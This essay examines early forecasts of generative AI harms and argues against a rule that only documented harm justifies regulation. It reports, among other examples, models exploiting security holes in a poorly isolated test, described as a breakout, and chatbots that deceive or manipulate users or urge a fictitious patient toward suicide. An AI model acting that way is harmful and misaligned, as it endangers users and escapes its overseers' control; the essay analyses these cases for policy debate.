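# Early forecasts of generative AI harms and the rule that only documented harm justifies action

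## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Between about 2018 and 2022, before most people had used one, a loose group of researchers and legal scholars predicted that these models would cause specific social harms: fake sexual images of real people, widespread misinformation, exploitation of the workers behind the training data, and a web filled with synthetic text. The harms critics, as they are called here, disagree on some points. They include the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and the legal scholar Danielle Citron.

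Several of the early forecasters later became prominent opponents of catastrophe forecasts, or warnings that AI may cause extinction, mass death or the loss of human control. They object that these forecasts rest on speculation and draw attention away from people whom AI harms today. This objection is in tension with their own early predictions, and that tension bears on how much evidence of harm a government should have before it restricts an AI system.

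### The exchange of March 2023

The best-known clash began on 22 March 2023 with an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people, including Musk, had signed within a week. The institute soon added, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), that it did not want to halt AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market.

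The signatories ran near and distant worries together. They asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and whether to automate away all jobs, and then went straight on to nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. For the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, they cited twelve works in a footnote. Several were books and papers about superintelligence. The first on the list was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major on the costs of ever larger language models. (A stochastic parrot, in their metaphor, strings words together by statistical pattern without understanding them.)

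All four objected. Bender wrote on Twitter that she and her colleagues had warned in late 2020 against rushing to build bigger models, but that the risks had "never been about 'too powerful A.I.'" Kahn reports that she named other risks: power concentrated in few hands, the reproduction of oppression, damage to the information ecosystem, and wasteful use of energy. Gebru objected to the citation itself in a post of 30 March, which the news site ForkLog reproduced. She said that the signatories had more or less reversed the paper's argument, since one of its main points was that people do harm by claiming that language models have human-competitive intelligence. Mitchell's remark to a reporter for Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* became the most quoted: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

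Tegmark replied in the same article that citing an author means claiming their support only for the sentence that carries the citation. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because the footnote is attached to the sentence about human-competitive intelligence, which is the one Gebru said her paper opposed. His other point, that short-term and long-term risks both deserve to be taken seriously, is stronger because it does not depend on the footnote.

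On 31 March the four published a joint statement through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded after Google pushed her out in the dispute over the paper. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that they agreed with some of the open letter's measures but thought fearmongering about "imagined" digital minds overshadowed them. They wrote that AI's harms are "real and present" and follow from what people and companies do with automated systems. They listed the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the explosion of synthetic media and the concentration of power, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and labour practices.

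Other researchers took similar positions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the letter would feed hype and make it harder to deal with harms "already occurring". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work also appears in the footnote, told Reuters that AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change without ever reaching human-level intelligence. She accepted that AI bears on existential threats and disagreed only about how, so she does not fit neatly into either camp. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whom the signatories had also cited, stood by the letter. He thought it sensible to consider events that seem unlikely but would be devastating.

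### The objection in 2026

Gebru made much the same case three and a half years later. AI executives had spent weeks warning of catastrophic risk, and on 29 September 2026 several of them signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump at the White House. Two days later, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru argued that company leaders were "marketing their systems as all-knowing" while lobbying to regulate themselves and so escape liability under existing law. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the regulation meant to restrain it.

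Gebru explained the mechanism more fully in a 2026 interview with the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁*. Her example was a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face that was widely reported as an AI breakout. She said that OpenAI's staff had trained models to exploit security holes and then tested them without properly isolating the test environment, and that the models did what they had been trained to do. Once people describe this as a superpowerful AI on the loose, she argued, they stop asking why the testers neglected basic precautions. She thinks talk of existential risk has the same effect on a larger scale and draws attention away from the water use and environmental damage of data centres, the errors of systems unfit for release, the taking of writers' and artists' work, and the effects of chatbots on children.

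She also rejected the phrase "slowing down AI", arguing that it assumes everyone must follow the same path, whatever the speed. She favours smaller models that organisations around the world build for specific tasks. She supports leaving time for full testing, but doubts that this is what the companies mean by slowing down.

In November, Gebru linked this to 2023. She told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that wealthy men write such a letter every few years, with the coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. She recalled asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. Musk replied that climate change would not kill every human, whereas AI could. Others share her wider complaint. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*,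 objected that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption ignores data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

The charge of self-interest is more plausible for 2026 than for 2023. Companies that warn of catastrophe and then sign voluntary standards do seem to prefer regulating themselves. But the 2023 signatories had asked for outside audits, legal liability for harm and, if necessary, a moratorium imposed by governments, which an industry trying to avoid oversight would be unlikely to request. A self-serving warning can also be true, so evidence of self-interest doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

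### The puzzle and the documented-harm rule

A harm forecast is a claim that a technology will cause a specific social harm, made before there is good evidence of that harm. The harms critics made many such forecasts. In a 2021 paper, Bender, Gebru and their colleagues warned that applications which believably mimic humans bring a risk of "extreme harms" (quoted in Willison 2023). They asked researchers to understand and model the effects beforehand to "block foreseeable harm". The evidence available to the critics varied from forecast to forecast, but nobody could yet have counted the people harmed by ChatGPT, which was released more than a year after the paper.

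The same thing happened in the 2023 dispute. Narayanan complained that the letter distracted from harms already occurring, and in the same thread he made a reasonable harm forecast of his own. He predicted that as developers connected language models to the internet, the models would make mistakes that cost individual people money or injured them.

If speculation is a bad basis for action, the harms critics' own actions need another justification. This problem is hardest for anyone who accepts the documented-harm rule, under which a government may restrict an AI system only once someone has shown that the system has already done harm. People often attribute this rule to the harms critics, and the critics' wording helps explain why. Mitchell spoke of active harms right now. The joint statement contains the phrase "real and present" and, in a passage that appears in DP Tribune's *Tech experts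 slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, "very real and very present".

The attribution is a simplification, however. Someone who says that present harm deserves attention first is ranking priorities. The rule goes further, because it would forbid a government to act on a forecast even when it had attention to spare. A person can easily accept that ranking without accepting the rule. A later section considers whether the critics themselves accept it, but the early forecasts are a good test of the rule whether or not the critics hold it.

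### The parts of a precautionary principle

The rival to the documented-harm rule is the precautionary principle, a rule for acting against a danger before its existence is certain. There are dozens of versions, mostly from environmental law, and nearly all of them have three parts: a threat (D), which is the kind and size of damage that triggers the principle; a knowledge condition (K), which sets how much evidence of the threat is enough; and a remedy (R), which is the action that the evidence permits or requires. Together they form the rule "if there is evidence of grade K that an activity threatens damage D, do R."

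The standard weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is weak because it rules out one reason for delay without requiring governments to act.

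The 2023 open letter is a strong version of the precautionary principle. Its signatories wanted nobody to build powerful AI systems until people could be "confident that their effects will be positive" and could expect to manage the risks. Under the Rio wording, someone must still identify a threat before any action is taken, whereas the letter shifts the burden of proof to developers, who must establish safety before they build. The signatories also wanted the required confidence to rise with the size of a system's possible effects.

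In these terms, the documented-harm rule sets the strictest possible knowledge condition. Only harm that has already occurred counts as sufficient evidence. This leaves no precaution in the principle, because people must be harmed before any restriction is imposed. Most people's views fall between this rule and the strong version, and vary with the other two parts. A government might require a label on synthetic images after one worrying laboratory test but want far more evidence before banning the software that makes them.

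The signatories also listed things on which society has already "hit pause", but their examples do not all support the same standard for how much must be known before acting. Of the two examples here, only human cloning is a precedent for acting on a forecast, since many countries outlawed it before anyone had cloned a human being. Eugenics is also on the list, but the restraint came after governments had sterilised large numbers of people.

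### Four grades of evidence

One problem with the documented-harm rule is that "documented" is ambiguous. Evidence about a harm comes in at least four grades, and people call most of them "documented".

- A **precursor harm** is a harm of the same type that an older technology or practice has already caused.
- A **capability demonstration** is a test showing that a system can produce harmful output, without showing that anyone was harmed.
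- A **reported case** is a single documented instance of harm to real people.
- A **measured effect** is the finding of a study that estimates how common a harm is, or how large.

In an invented example, a firm sells a program that can copy anyone's voice from thirty seconds of audio. For years, scammers have phoned old people and pretended to be a grandchild in trouble, so the precursor harm predates the program. In March, a university laboratory plays fifty parents copies of their children's voices, and forty mistake the copy for their child. In June, a retired teacher sends £4,000 to a caller with her son's voice, and the police establish that the call was synthetic. The following spring, a survey of 20,000 households finds that one in 400 has lost money this way.

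Suppose three legislators on a committee all promise to restrict the program as soon as its harm is documented. Despite making the same promise, one votes for restriction in March, after a laboratory test, another in June, and the third the next spring. Strictly, the rule doesn't justify the March vote, because nobody in the laboratory lost anything, but in ordinary argument people often cite such tests as documentation.

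The grades of evidence establish different things, so they cannot simply be ranked from weak to strong. A capability demonstration shows whether something can happen, a reported case shows whether it has happened, and a measured effect shows how much it matters across a population. A careful laboratory test can be far more reliable than a newspaper story about one victim, and a large survey may find that a harm with several dreadful reported cases is rare.

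Some real events fall between the grades. The interviewer for 澎湃新闻 asked Gebru about one. According to American press reports, a US military AI system had mistaken a merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material, and forces were preparing to board when an officer discovered that an AI had produced the report and that it was wrong. Gebru held the makers responsible if they had marketed the system for work it could not do, and the users if they acted on its output without checking it. She said no such system should be used in military decisions without thorough validation. The error was hardly a test result, since it happened on patrol, but it was not a reported case of harm either, because nobody was hurt. Under a strict reading of the documented-harm rule, a government would have no grounds to restrict the system until a boarding had caused harm.

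## What the critics predicted, and on what evidence

The critics who warned of these harms published their forecasts, so it is easy to check what they predicted and what evidence they had. Most of the forecasts are in a 2018 law article on deepfakes, the 2021 paper on stochastic parrots, and a catalogue of risks that researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind published in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. Some forecasts concerned harms that people were already experiencing. Others rested on a laboratory test or on little more than a chain of reasoning. Hardly any included a date or a probability, so it is hard to say what would have proved them wrong.

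### Deepfakes, 2018

A deepfake is a synthetic image, recording or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. In *Deep Fakes*, the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) set out to survey all the harms that deepfakes might do. They dated their draft 14 July 2018 but added material before the *California Law Review* published the paper in 2019 (one footnote cites a news story from April 2019), so a few claims may be later than the draft.

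They expected deepfakes to improve quickly because of generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes, a second tries to distinguish them from real examples, and the results are used to improve the first. They expected the technology to spread because, unlike nuclear weapons, it requires no scarce material such as plutonium that a government can restrict. The only rare ingredient is know-how, which academics and companies often want to publish. People were already using a program called FakeApp. A *New York Times* reporter used it to put his own face on the actor Chris Pratt's body, with 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of Pratt.

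Chesney and Citron expected deepfakes to spread on social media because people pass on what others seem to believe and like material that is new and alarming. They cited a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter, which found that users were 70 per cent more likely to retweet false stories than accurate ones.

Sexual exploitation was the best supported of their forecasts, because it had already begun. The word "deepfake" comes from videos that put celebrities' faces into pornography, and a Reddit forum for them had drawn more than 100,000 users before it closed. One Reddit user wanted to make a video of an ex-girlfriend. Another man, on Discord, a chat service, said he had made one of a girl he had known at high school, using about 380 photographs from her Instagram and Facebook accounts. Both accounts come from the men themselves. The scale of the abuse and who its victims would be were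 still matters of forecast. Chesney and Citron thought most victims would be female, as most victims of cyberstalking and non-consensual pornography already were, but they did not estimate how many there would be.

Chesney and Citron's second forecast was sabotage. A rival could release a fake video just before an employer, a business partner or a sports team had to make a choice, and the truth might come out too late to matter. Their evidence was a harm that predated deepfakes. In a 2009 Microsoft study, more than 90 per cent of employers used search results in judging job candidates, and the results often counted against the candidates. Chesney and Citron had no example of someone losing a job because of a deepfake. Two further examples were also hypothetical. They suggested that blackmailers would use deepfakes, and that a criminal who falsely claimed to have kidnapped someone might collect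 a ransom more easily with a synthetic recording of the supposed victim.

Chesney and Citron were more confident about elections than their evidence allowed. They argued that well-timed fakes of candidates were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". Their main precedent was the 2017 French election, in which Russian agents stole documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, altered some and released many. The operation failed because the agents were careless and released the documents too early, and because Macron's staff had planted false documents to confuse them. Chesney and Citron called this a dodged bullet. It does show that a hostile state had the motive, but it is also evidence that such operations can fail for reasons that better video wouldn't fix. The forecast also had no deadline, so no run of untroubled elections could refute it.

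Chesney and Citron also had evidence of what the technology could do, a video in which researchers at the University of Washington made Barack Obama appear to say things he hadn't said. They had a recent example of a cruder fake too. In March 2018 someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that she seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Many people believed it, although the original was easy to find and journalists quickly exposed the fake. Chesney and Citron reasoned that a more convincing fake of a less famous person would do more damage.

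Chesney and Citron's most original forecast was the liar's dividend, the advantage a liar gains when genuine evidence can pass for fake. A politician recorded taking a bribe can say that the recording is a deepfake, and warnings about deepfakes, including Chesney and Citron's own, make that denial more plausible by making the public more aware of them. They cited no case of anyone using the excuse, but argued from a precursor, politicians' habit of dismissing accurate reporting as "fake news".

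One of the critics' more concrete predictions was that companies would sell tamper-proof records of a customer's movements and words, so that a customer targeted by a deepfake would have an alibi. They thought that few individuals might want this but employers might insist on it, and that the loss of privacy could be worse than the fakes.

Despite their alarm, Chesney and Citron proposed moderate remedies, none of which would have stopped anyone from developing the software. They opposed a flat ban on deepfakes because it would also cover satire, art and teaching, and would probably fail in court. The US Supreme Court had held in 2012 that falsity alone does not remove speech from constitutional protection. Their main proposal was to amend Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for what users post, so that platforms would keep this protection only if they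 took "reasonable steps" to prevent illegal uses. The change could expire after a set period unless Congress renewed it, and Congress would collect data on its effects in the meantime. They also wanted the president to declare a national emergency that would allow economic sanctions on foreigners who inject false information into American politics.

### Language models, 2020–2021

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made similar forecasts about text. They presented the paper in March 2021, but a draft existed months earlier. Bender's list of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, includes articles about it from 3 and 4 December 2020.

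Their forecasts share one mechanism. When people read fluent prose in their own language, they assume that somebody meant it and will take responsibility for it. On this account, a language model has no intentions and often nobody takes responsibility for its output, but readers make the assumption anyway. Generated text can therefore have the same effect on them as text from an accountable author.

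The first forecast was that language models would reproduce and even amplify the biases in their training data. Bender and colleagues pointed out that the developers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gathered its training text by following links that Reddit users had posted. In 2016, 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. A model trained on what such groups write and share picks up their assumptions and repeats them in its output. Some readers belong to the groups this output demeans and are harmed directly, while others have a prejudice confirmed and go on to treat people worse.

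The evidence gets weaker further along this chain. There were surveys of who writes on the internet and many capability demonstrations of bias in models. In one, Gehman and colleagues got models to produce highly toxic sentences from harmless prompts, and they found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in GPT-2's training data. For the last step, from text to injured reader, Bender and colleagues relied on a precursor harm, citing older psychological research on the effects of slights and stereotypes. They cited no studies of people reading biased text from a language model, and in 2020 there were few such readers to study.

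The critics acknowledged the limits of laboratory tests. An auditor must already know which groups to check for bias, and most audits began from categories in American law, such as race and gender. An audit might therefore find no bias only because nobody had thought of the right test.

The second forecast concerned people who want text in bulk and don't care whether it is true. Some examples were mundane, such as services that write students' term papers, or a bot that someone had released on Reddit in October 2020 using GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2. The serious example was extremist recruitment, for which the critics relied on a test by the researchers Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse.

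McGuffie and Newhouse gave GPT-3 short prompts on extremist themes. When they prompted it about a Russian mercenary group, the model continued in question-and-answer form and produced a long, detailed biography of the group's leader. It could also write as a conspiracy theorist. They reported that every example in their paper came from the first or second attempt, so they had not picked a few successes from hundreds of failures. Bender and colleagues concluded from these results that a small extremist group could fill its message boards with synthetic members, and a newcomer would feel surrounded by people who agreed with him.

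This is a fairly good demonstration of capability, since it shows that the text was easy to get. It does not show that anyone was recruited. Recruitment would require an extremist group to use the model, newcomers to read the posts and find them persuasive, and some of them to join who would otherwise have stayed away. Violence, the harm that Bender and colleagues feared most, would be a further step. Their forecast described what would follow if groups used the models in this way, and they did not say how likely that was.

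The third forecast, only a few clauses long, was that synthetic text would go onto the web, developers would collect it along with everything else, and the next generation of models would learn from it. This is an early forecast of content pollution, the spread of synthetic material until reliable material is harder to find. Bender and colleagues' only evidence was the way developers collected data, which was arguably enough, since developers were already copying huge parts of the web. They worried that stereotypes and abuse would build up from one generation of models to the next, but they did not predict that training on synthetic text would make models worse at their tasks, so the forecast is narrower than it may look in hindsight.

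"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" contains one clear reported case of harm. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man whose Facebook post said "good morning" in Arabic, because translation software had translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". Bender and colleagues argued that larger models would make such errors harder to notice, because longer, smoother translations give readers fewer clues that something is wrong. The arrest involved an earlier system, so it was a precursor to the harms they expected from larger models.

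In *Situating Search* (2022), Bender and the information scientist Chirag Shah argued against proposals to replace a search engine's list of sources with answers from a language model. They said this would hide where information comes from and make it harder to verify.

Bender and colleagues addressed their 2021 demands to other researchers. They wanted developers to collect only as much data as they could document, to consult the people a system might affect, and to hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works back to the causes. They thought this work most valuable early on, "rather than as a post-hoc discovery of risks", because researchers who have committed to an idea are reluctant to drop it. They called work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development". On legislation, they only asked whether policies could regulate the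 models effectively. They wanted the people building the models to show restraint before harm occurred, whereas the documented-harm rule is about restriction by governments.

### "Observed" and "anticipated" risks, 2022

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) was more systematic. Its 23 authors worked at DeepMind, which was building large language models. They held workshops to think up possible risks, searched the literature for any they had missed, and sorted the results into six areas. Unlike the earlier forecasters, they also labelled each risk by the state of the evidence.

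An "observed" risk is one that researchers have "already been evidenced in LMs", in the paper's wording, LMs being language models. An "anticipated" risk has not appeared yet, but the authors considered it likely enough to deserve attention, usually because of experience with other language technologies. The abstract gives the total as 21 risks, while the text has headings for ten observed and ten anticipated ones. The anticipated risks were:

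- correct guesses about private facts, such as a person's sexual orientation or religion, from what they write
- help with writing malicious code
- fraud, scams and targeted manipulation
- illegitimate surveillance and censorship
- excessive reliance on chatbots that seem human
- the use of people's trust in chatbots to extract private information
- chatbots that nudge, deceive or manipulate their users
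- greater inequality and worse jobs
- damage to creative economies
- unequal access to the benefits

Weidinger and colleagues expected more of these risks to be observed over time. This forecast was loose, since they didn't say how many or by when.

The labels don't settle what counts as documented, because "observed" describes the risk and not the harm. One observed risk is that false information will cause material harm in fields such as medicine. Part of the evidence is a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot built on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide, and the chatbot answered that the patient should. The answer is appalling and a good reason to keep such a system away from patients, but no real patient was involved. Under the strict documented-harm rule, this observed risk would not justify a restriction.

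The clearest case is disinformation, which Weidinger and colleagues classed as an observed risk under the heading "Making disinformation cheaper and more effective". They cited experiments in which human raters could not tell synthetic fake news from fake news written by people, and a college student who made headlines by showing that GPT-3 could write convincing fake news. This evidence shows that a model can produce the material, but it doesn't establish the two claims in the heading, that using a model costs less than hiring people and that the results change more minds. Weidinger and colleagues mentioned a prediction that human writers would remain cheaper, but thought it "equally possible" that models would lower the cost, which is about as close as any of these forecasters came to stating a probability.

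The critics also had a precedent from 2017, when automated submissions undermined a public consultation by giving a false impression of majority opinion. A language model could do the same with more varied submissions.

Weidinger and colleagues classed fraud as an anticipated harm. They thought criminals could train a model on someone's past speech to impersonate them, or have it write personal and persuasive scam emails and keep up a conversation with the victim over several exchanges. They also put cheating in exams under this heading. They cited no evidence for any of these uses. Yet email fraud was among the most common crimes on the internet, and a model that can write convincing fake news can presumably write a convincing fake letter from a bank. The case for fraud seems weaker than the case for disinformation only because researchers had run experiments on fake news, while the paper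 cites none on scams.

The labels look even less consistent when applied to creative work. The worry was that a model could make an artist's work less profitable by producing a substitute that didn't copy enough of it to infringe copyright. People had already used OpenAI's models to write fiction that resembled Neil Gaiman's and Terry Pratchett's, and verse that resembled Robert Frost's and Maya Angelou's. Weidinger and colleagues took these as a sign that imitation was possible but still labelled the risk "anticipated", presumably because no writer had yet lost income. That standard is reasonable, but applying it to disinformation would have made that risk "anticipated" too.

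Some entries labelled "observed" had stronger evidence of harm. GPT-2 had given out real people's telephone numbers and email addresses, and there were estimates of the carbon emitted in training particular models, including 552 tonnes for GPT-3. For other entries, "observed" mainly means that somebody had tested a model for the problem, so the label alone doesn't show that the evidence of harm was stronger.

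The evidence for the anticipated risks was also uneven. For chatbots, the authors had experiments with earlier systems, including one in which people disclosed more private information to a humanlike chatbot than to a machinelike one. For employment, they extrapolated from industrial robots and thought the risk of widespread unemployment in the short to medium term was "relatively low". They worried more that the new jobs would be bad. Forecasters rarely say which harms they do not expect, and doing so made this forecast easier to check.

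They directed most of their recommendations at laboratories like their own. To prevent malicious uses, they mainly proposed limiting access to models and monitoring what people did with them. They argued that the duty to reduce risks fell largely on developers, because few outsiders had the access or computing power to examine a model, and some problems are easier to fix in training than afterwards. They mentioned public policy as a possible remedy but did not ask for any particular law against the models. For some high-stakes uses, it might be impossible to show that a model was safe enough, which could rule those uses out.

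### The missing workers

Neither of the two early papers on language models predicted the exploitation of data workers, who label, filter and rate the material on which developers train models. The critics now describe this exploitation as one of the main harms of AI, and Bender, Gebru and their co-authors included it in the joint statement they issued in March 2023.

Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out the working conditions of the people who label training data, because they covered only the risks of operating language models. They referred readers to Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, whose book *Ghost Work* (2019) is about the hidden human labour behind automated services. In the same part of the paper, they also set superintelligence aside and referred readers elsewhere. The closest they came to discussing data workers was a remark that language models might create many low-paid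 jobs, such as moderating content.

The omission is odder in the 2021 paper, because Bender and colleagues asked developers to spend much more on selecting and documenting their data. They did not discuss who would do that work or what those people would be paid.

Later accounts blur what the paper had warned about. On 17 March 2023, five days before the open letter on pausing AI, Gebru's institute, DAIR, held *Stochastic Parrots Day* to look back at the paper. The organisers wrote on the event page that "many of the harms the paper has warned about and more" had occurred. Their first example, an engineer who claimed that chatbots are sentient, fits the paper's long explanation of why people find a mind behind fluent text. Their second, exploited workers filtering hateful content, can only belong under "and more", because the paper had not warned about it.

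Bender's slides for her February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, list "ghost work" among the ways the AI industry dehumanises people. According to the summary in AInauten's *Emily Bender sets the record straight on stochastic parrots* (2026), she told the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in June that the 2021 paper had missed a major harm: exploitative data labour, together with the large-scale use of creative and intellectual work as training data. Her point about creative work concerns what developers had taken to train their models, whereas DeepMind's researchers anticipated that the models' output would damage creative economies.

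Neither paper should get credit for predicting the exploitation of data workers, although evidence of it was already available. *Ghost Work* had been out for more than a year when Bender and her colleagues wrote, whereas nobody had seen a language model recruit an extremist. The critics focused on what might happen once a model's output reached the public, rather than on the best-documented harms. The workers were involved earlier in the process, at a stage that Bender and her colleagues weren't examining and the DeepMind team had decided to exclude.

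### The forecasts side by side

The evidence column uses the four grades set out earlier, and gives the best evidence that the forecasters themselves cited.

| Forecast | Source and date | Mechanism | Best evidence at the time | Date, size or probability | Action asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Chesney and Citron, 2018–19 | Cheap face-swapping tools and public photographs | Reported cases | Most victims female; no number or date | Platforms lose legal immunity unless they take reasonable steps |
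| Sabotage of careers and businesses | Chesney and Citron, 2018–19 | A fake appears just before an irreversible decision | Precursor harm | None | As above, plus existing civil and criminal law |
| Deepfakes that swing elections | Chesney and Citron, 2018–19 | A fake appears too late to debunk | Precursor harm; capability demonstration | "Sooner or later" | Sanctions on foreign actors; platform liability |
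| Liar's dividend | Chesney and Citron, 2018–19 | Public awareness of fakes makes denial plausible | Precursor harm ("fake news") | Grows with public awareness; no figure | Users can challenge a platform's decision that a post is fake |
| Amplified bias | Bender and colleagues, 2020–21 | Skewed training data, then wide circulation of output | Capability demonstrations; precursor harm | None | Smaller, documented datasets |
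| Text in bulk for extremists and others | Bender and colleagues, 2020–21 | Synthetic posts make a group look large | Capability demonstration | None; stated as a conditional | Planning for misuse before building |
| Synthetic text in later training data | Bender and colleagues, 2020–21 | Developers collect earlier models' output from the web | Inference from how developers gather data | None | Careful selection of data |
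| Cheaper disinformation ("observed") | Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | Models replace or assist human writers | Capability demonstrations; precursor harm | Lower cost "equally possible" | Limited access and monitoring |
| Fraud and scams ("anticipated") | Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | Impersonation and personalised messages in bulk | None cited | None | Limited access and monitoring |
| Damage to creative work ("anticipated") | Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | Legal substitutes for an artist's work | Capability demonstrations of imitation | None | Nothing specific |

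## The case that these forecasts defeat a documented-harm rule

The documented-harm rule allows no exceptions, so one clear case in which a government should have acted sooner is enough to refute it. Some of the forecasts made between 2018 and 2022 look like such cases. The argument has six steps:

1. Under the documented-harm rule, a government may restrict an AI system only once someone has shown that the system has already done harm.
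2. When the critics warned about deepfakes and bulk synthetic text, nobody had yet shown most of the harm they predicted.
3. A government that followed the rule would therefore have done nothing about that harm.
4. Some restriction was justified at the time.
5. So the rule is false.
6. So nobody can dismiss a catastrophe forecast merely because the harm is undocumented.

Anyone who accepts steps 1, 2 and 4 has to give up the rule. Step 2 is weaker for deepfakes than it sounds, because Chesney and Citron already had reported cases of sexual deepfakes, and a government that counted these as documentation could have acted at once. Sexual deepfakes are therefore a counterexample only to a stricter version of the rule, which makes a government wait for a measured effect. Bulk synthetic text is a better counterexample, because in 2020 there was good evidence that GPT-3 would write extremist material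 when prompted, but none that its output had recruited anybody.

Step 4 is harder to assess, partly because the critics asked for so little that the rule forbids. Someone who holds the rule could accept both platform liability and the appeals to other researchers, since neither restricts an AI system. The argument needs an example of a measure that does. Suppose that in 2020 a government had required companies selling access to text generators to keep customer records and cut off anyone who used the software to fill a forum with fake members. This would have been cheap and easy to repeal, and it is hard to see why the government should have had to wait until such a forum had recruited someone.

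That is only an intuition, and a firm believer in the rule can reject it. The best reasons for accepting it come from works that supply premises for step 4 but do not build their case on the critics' forecasts. Two of the main ones are older than the forecasts: *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British historian of science David Collingridge, and the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a study of hazards that governments were slow to control. More recently, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises politicians and researchers who set the standard of evidence for AI regulation too high, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between acting early and waiting as an "evidence dilemma".

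### How waiting makes control harder

To control a technology, people must know what harm it will do while they can still change it. Collingridge thought they rarely do. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his statement of the problem. While a technology is young and easy to change, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are obvious, firms and customers depend on the technology, and control has become "costly and slow".

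A government that follows the documented-harm rule always chooses the later date. This can matter a lot for generative models, because some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall these models and that users can more easily remove the models' safeguards. If someone documents the harm a year after release, a government can stop the developer from distributing more copies, but the copies people have already downloaded will still work.

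Still, the dilemma is hard to use against the rule, because the case against the rule depends on at least some harms being foreseeable. If nobody can foresee a technology's effects while it is new, the critics' forecasts were guesses, and a government had no more reason to act on them than to wait.

Some of these forecasts are probably reliable enough to act on before harm is documented. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, a new technology often does harm through a familiar mechanism. Chemists, for example, already know what a new engine's exhaust contains and what those gases do in the air. Most of the big successes in controlling environmental and safety risks over the past forty years involved risks of this kind. Sexual deepfakes fit the pattern fairly well, because people knew what the circulation of intimate pictures does to a victim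 long before software could fake them. The article also lists risks that are hard to manage, including those that depend on social and political responses and those that come from diffuse, loosely defined capabilities. Political misinformation from language models fits both descriptions, so a government had less reason to trust forecasts about it.

Collingridge thought the answer was to make decisions that would be tolerable if they proved wrong, not to forecast better. Genus and Stirling describe his methods, which include keeping alternatives available, preferring many small installations to a few huge ones, and choosing options with a low "control cost", the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. On this view, a government in 2020 could have acted without knowing whether extremists would use text generators. It could have preferred that companies run the models on their own computers,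 where they could withdraw them, rather than let anyone download a copy. The same test would presumably favour regulations that legislators can easily repeal.

Waiting has worked tolerably well for some risks. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of cars: "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first", and governments later made manufacturers clean them up. Acting afterwards counts as success only if the damage builds up gradually and nothing collapses in the meantime.

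### Why documentation comes late

Leaded petrol is one of the European Environment Agency's clearest examples of a harm that grew while the evidence was missing. At a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925, many experts warned that leaded petrol would probably damage people's health. An alcohol additive worked equally well, and the experts considered it cleaner. Oil companies sold leaded petrol anyway, and for several decades almost nobody outside the industry studied its effects. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times more lead in their bodies than before the industrial revolution. By the mid-1970s, leaded petrol released about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air in both the United States and Europe.

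The documented-harm rule would have protected leaded petrol for most of that time, and the companies that sold it were also the main source of information about its safety. The experts of 1925 had more than speculation to go on. People had known since Roman times that lead is poisonous, so the experts had what this report earlier called a precursor harm.

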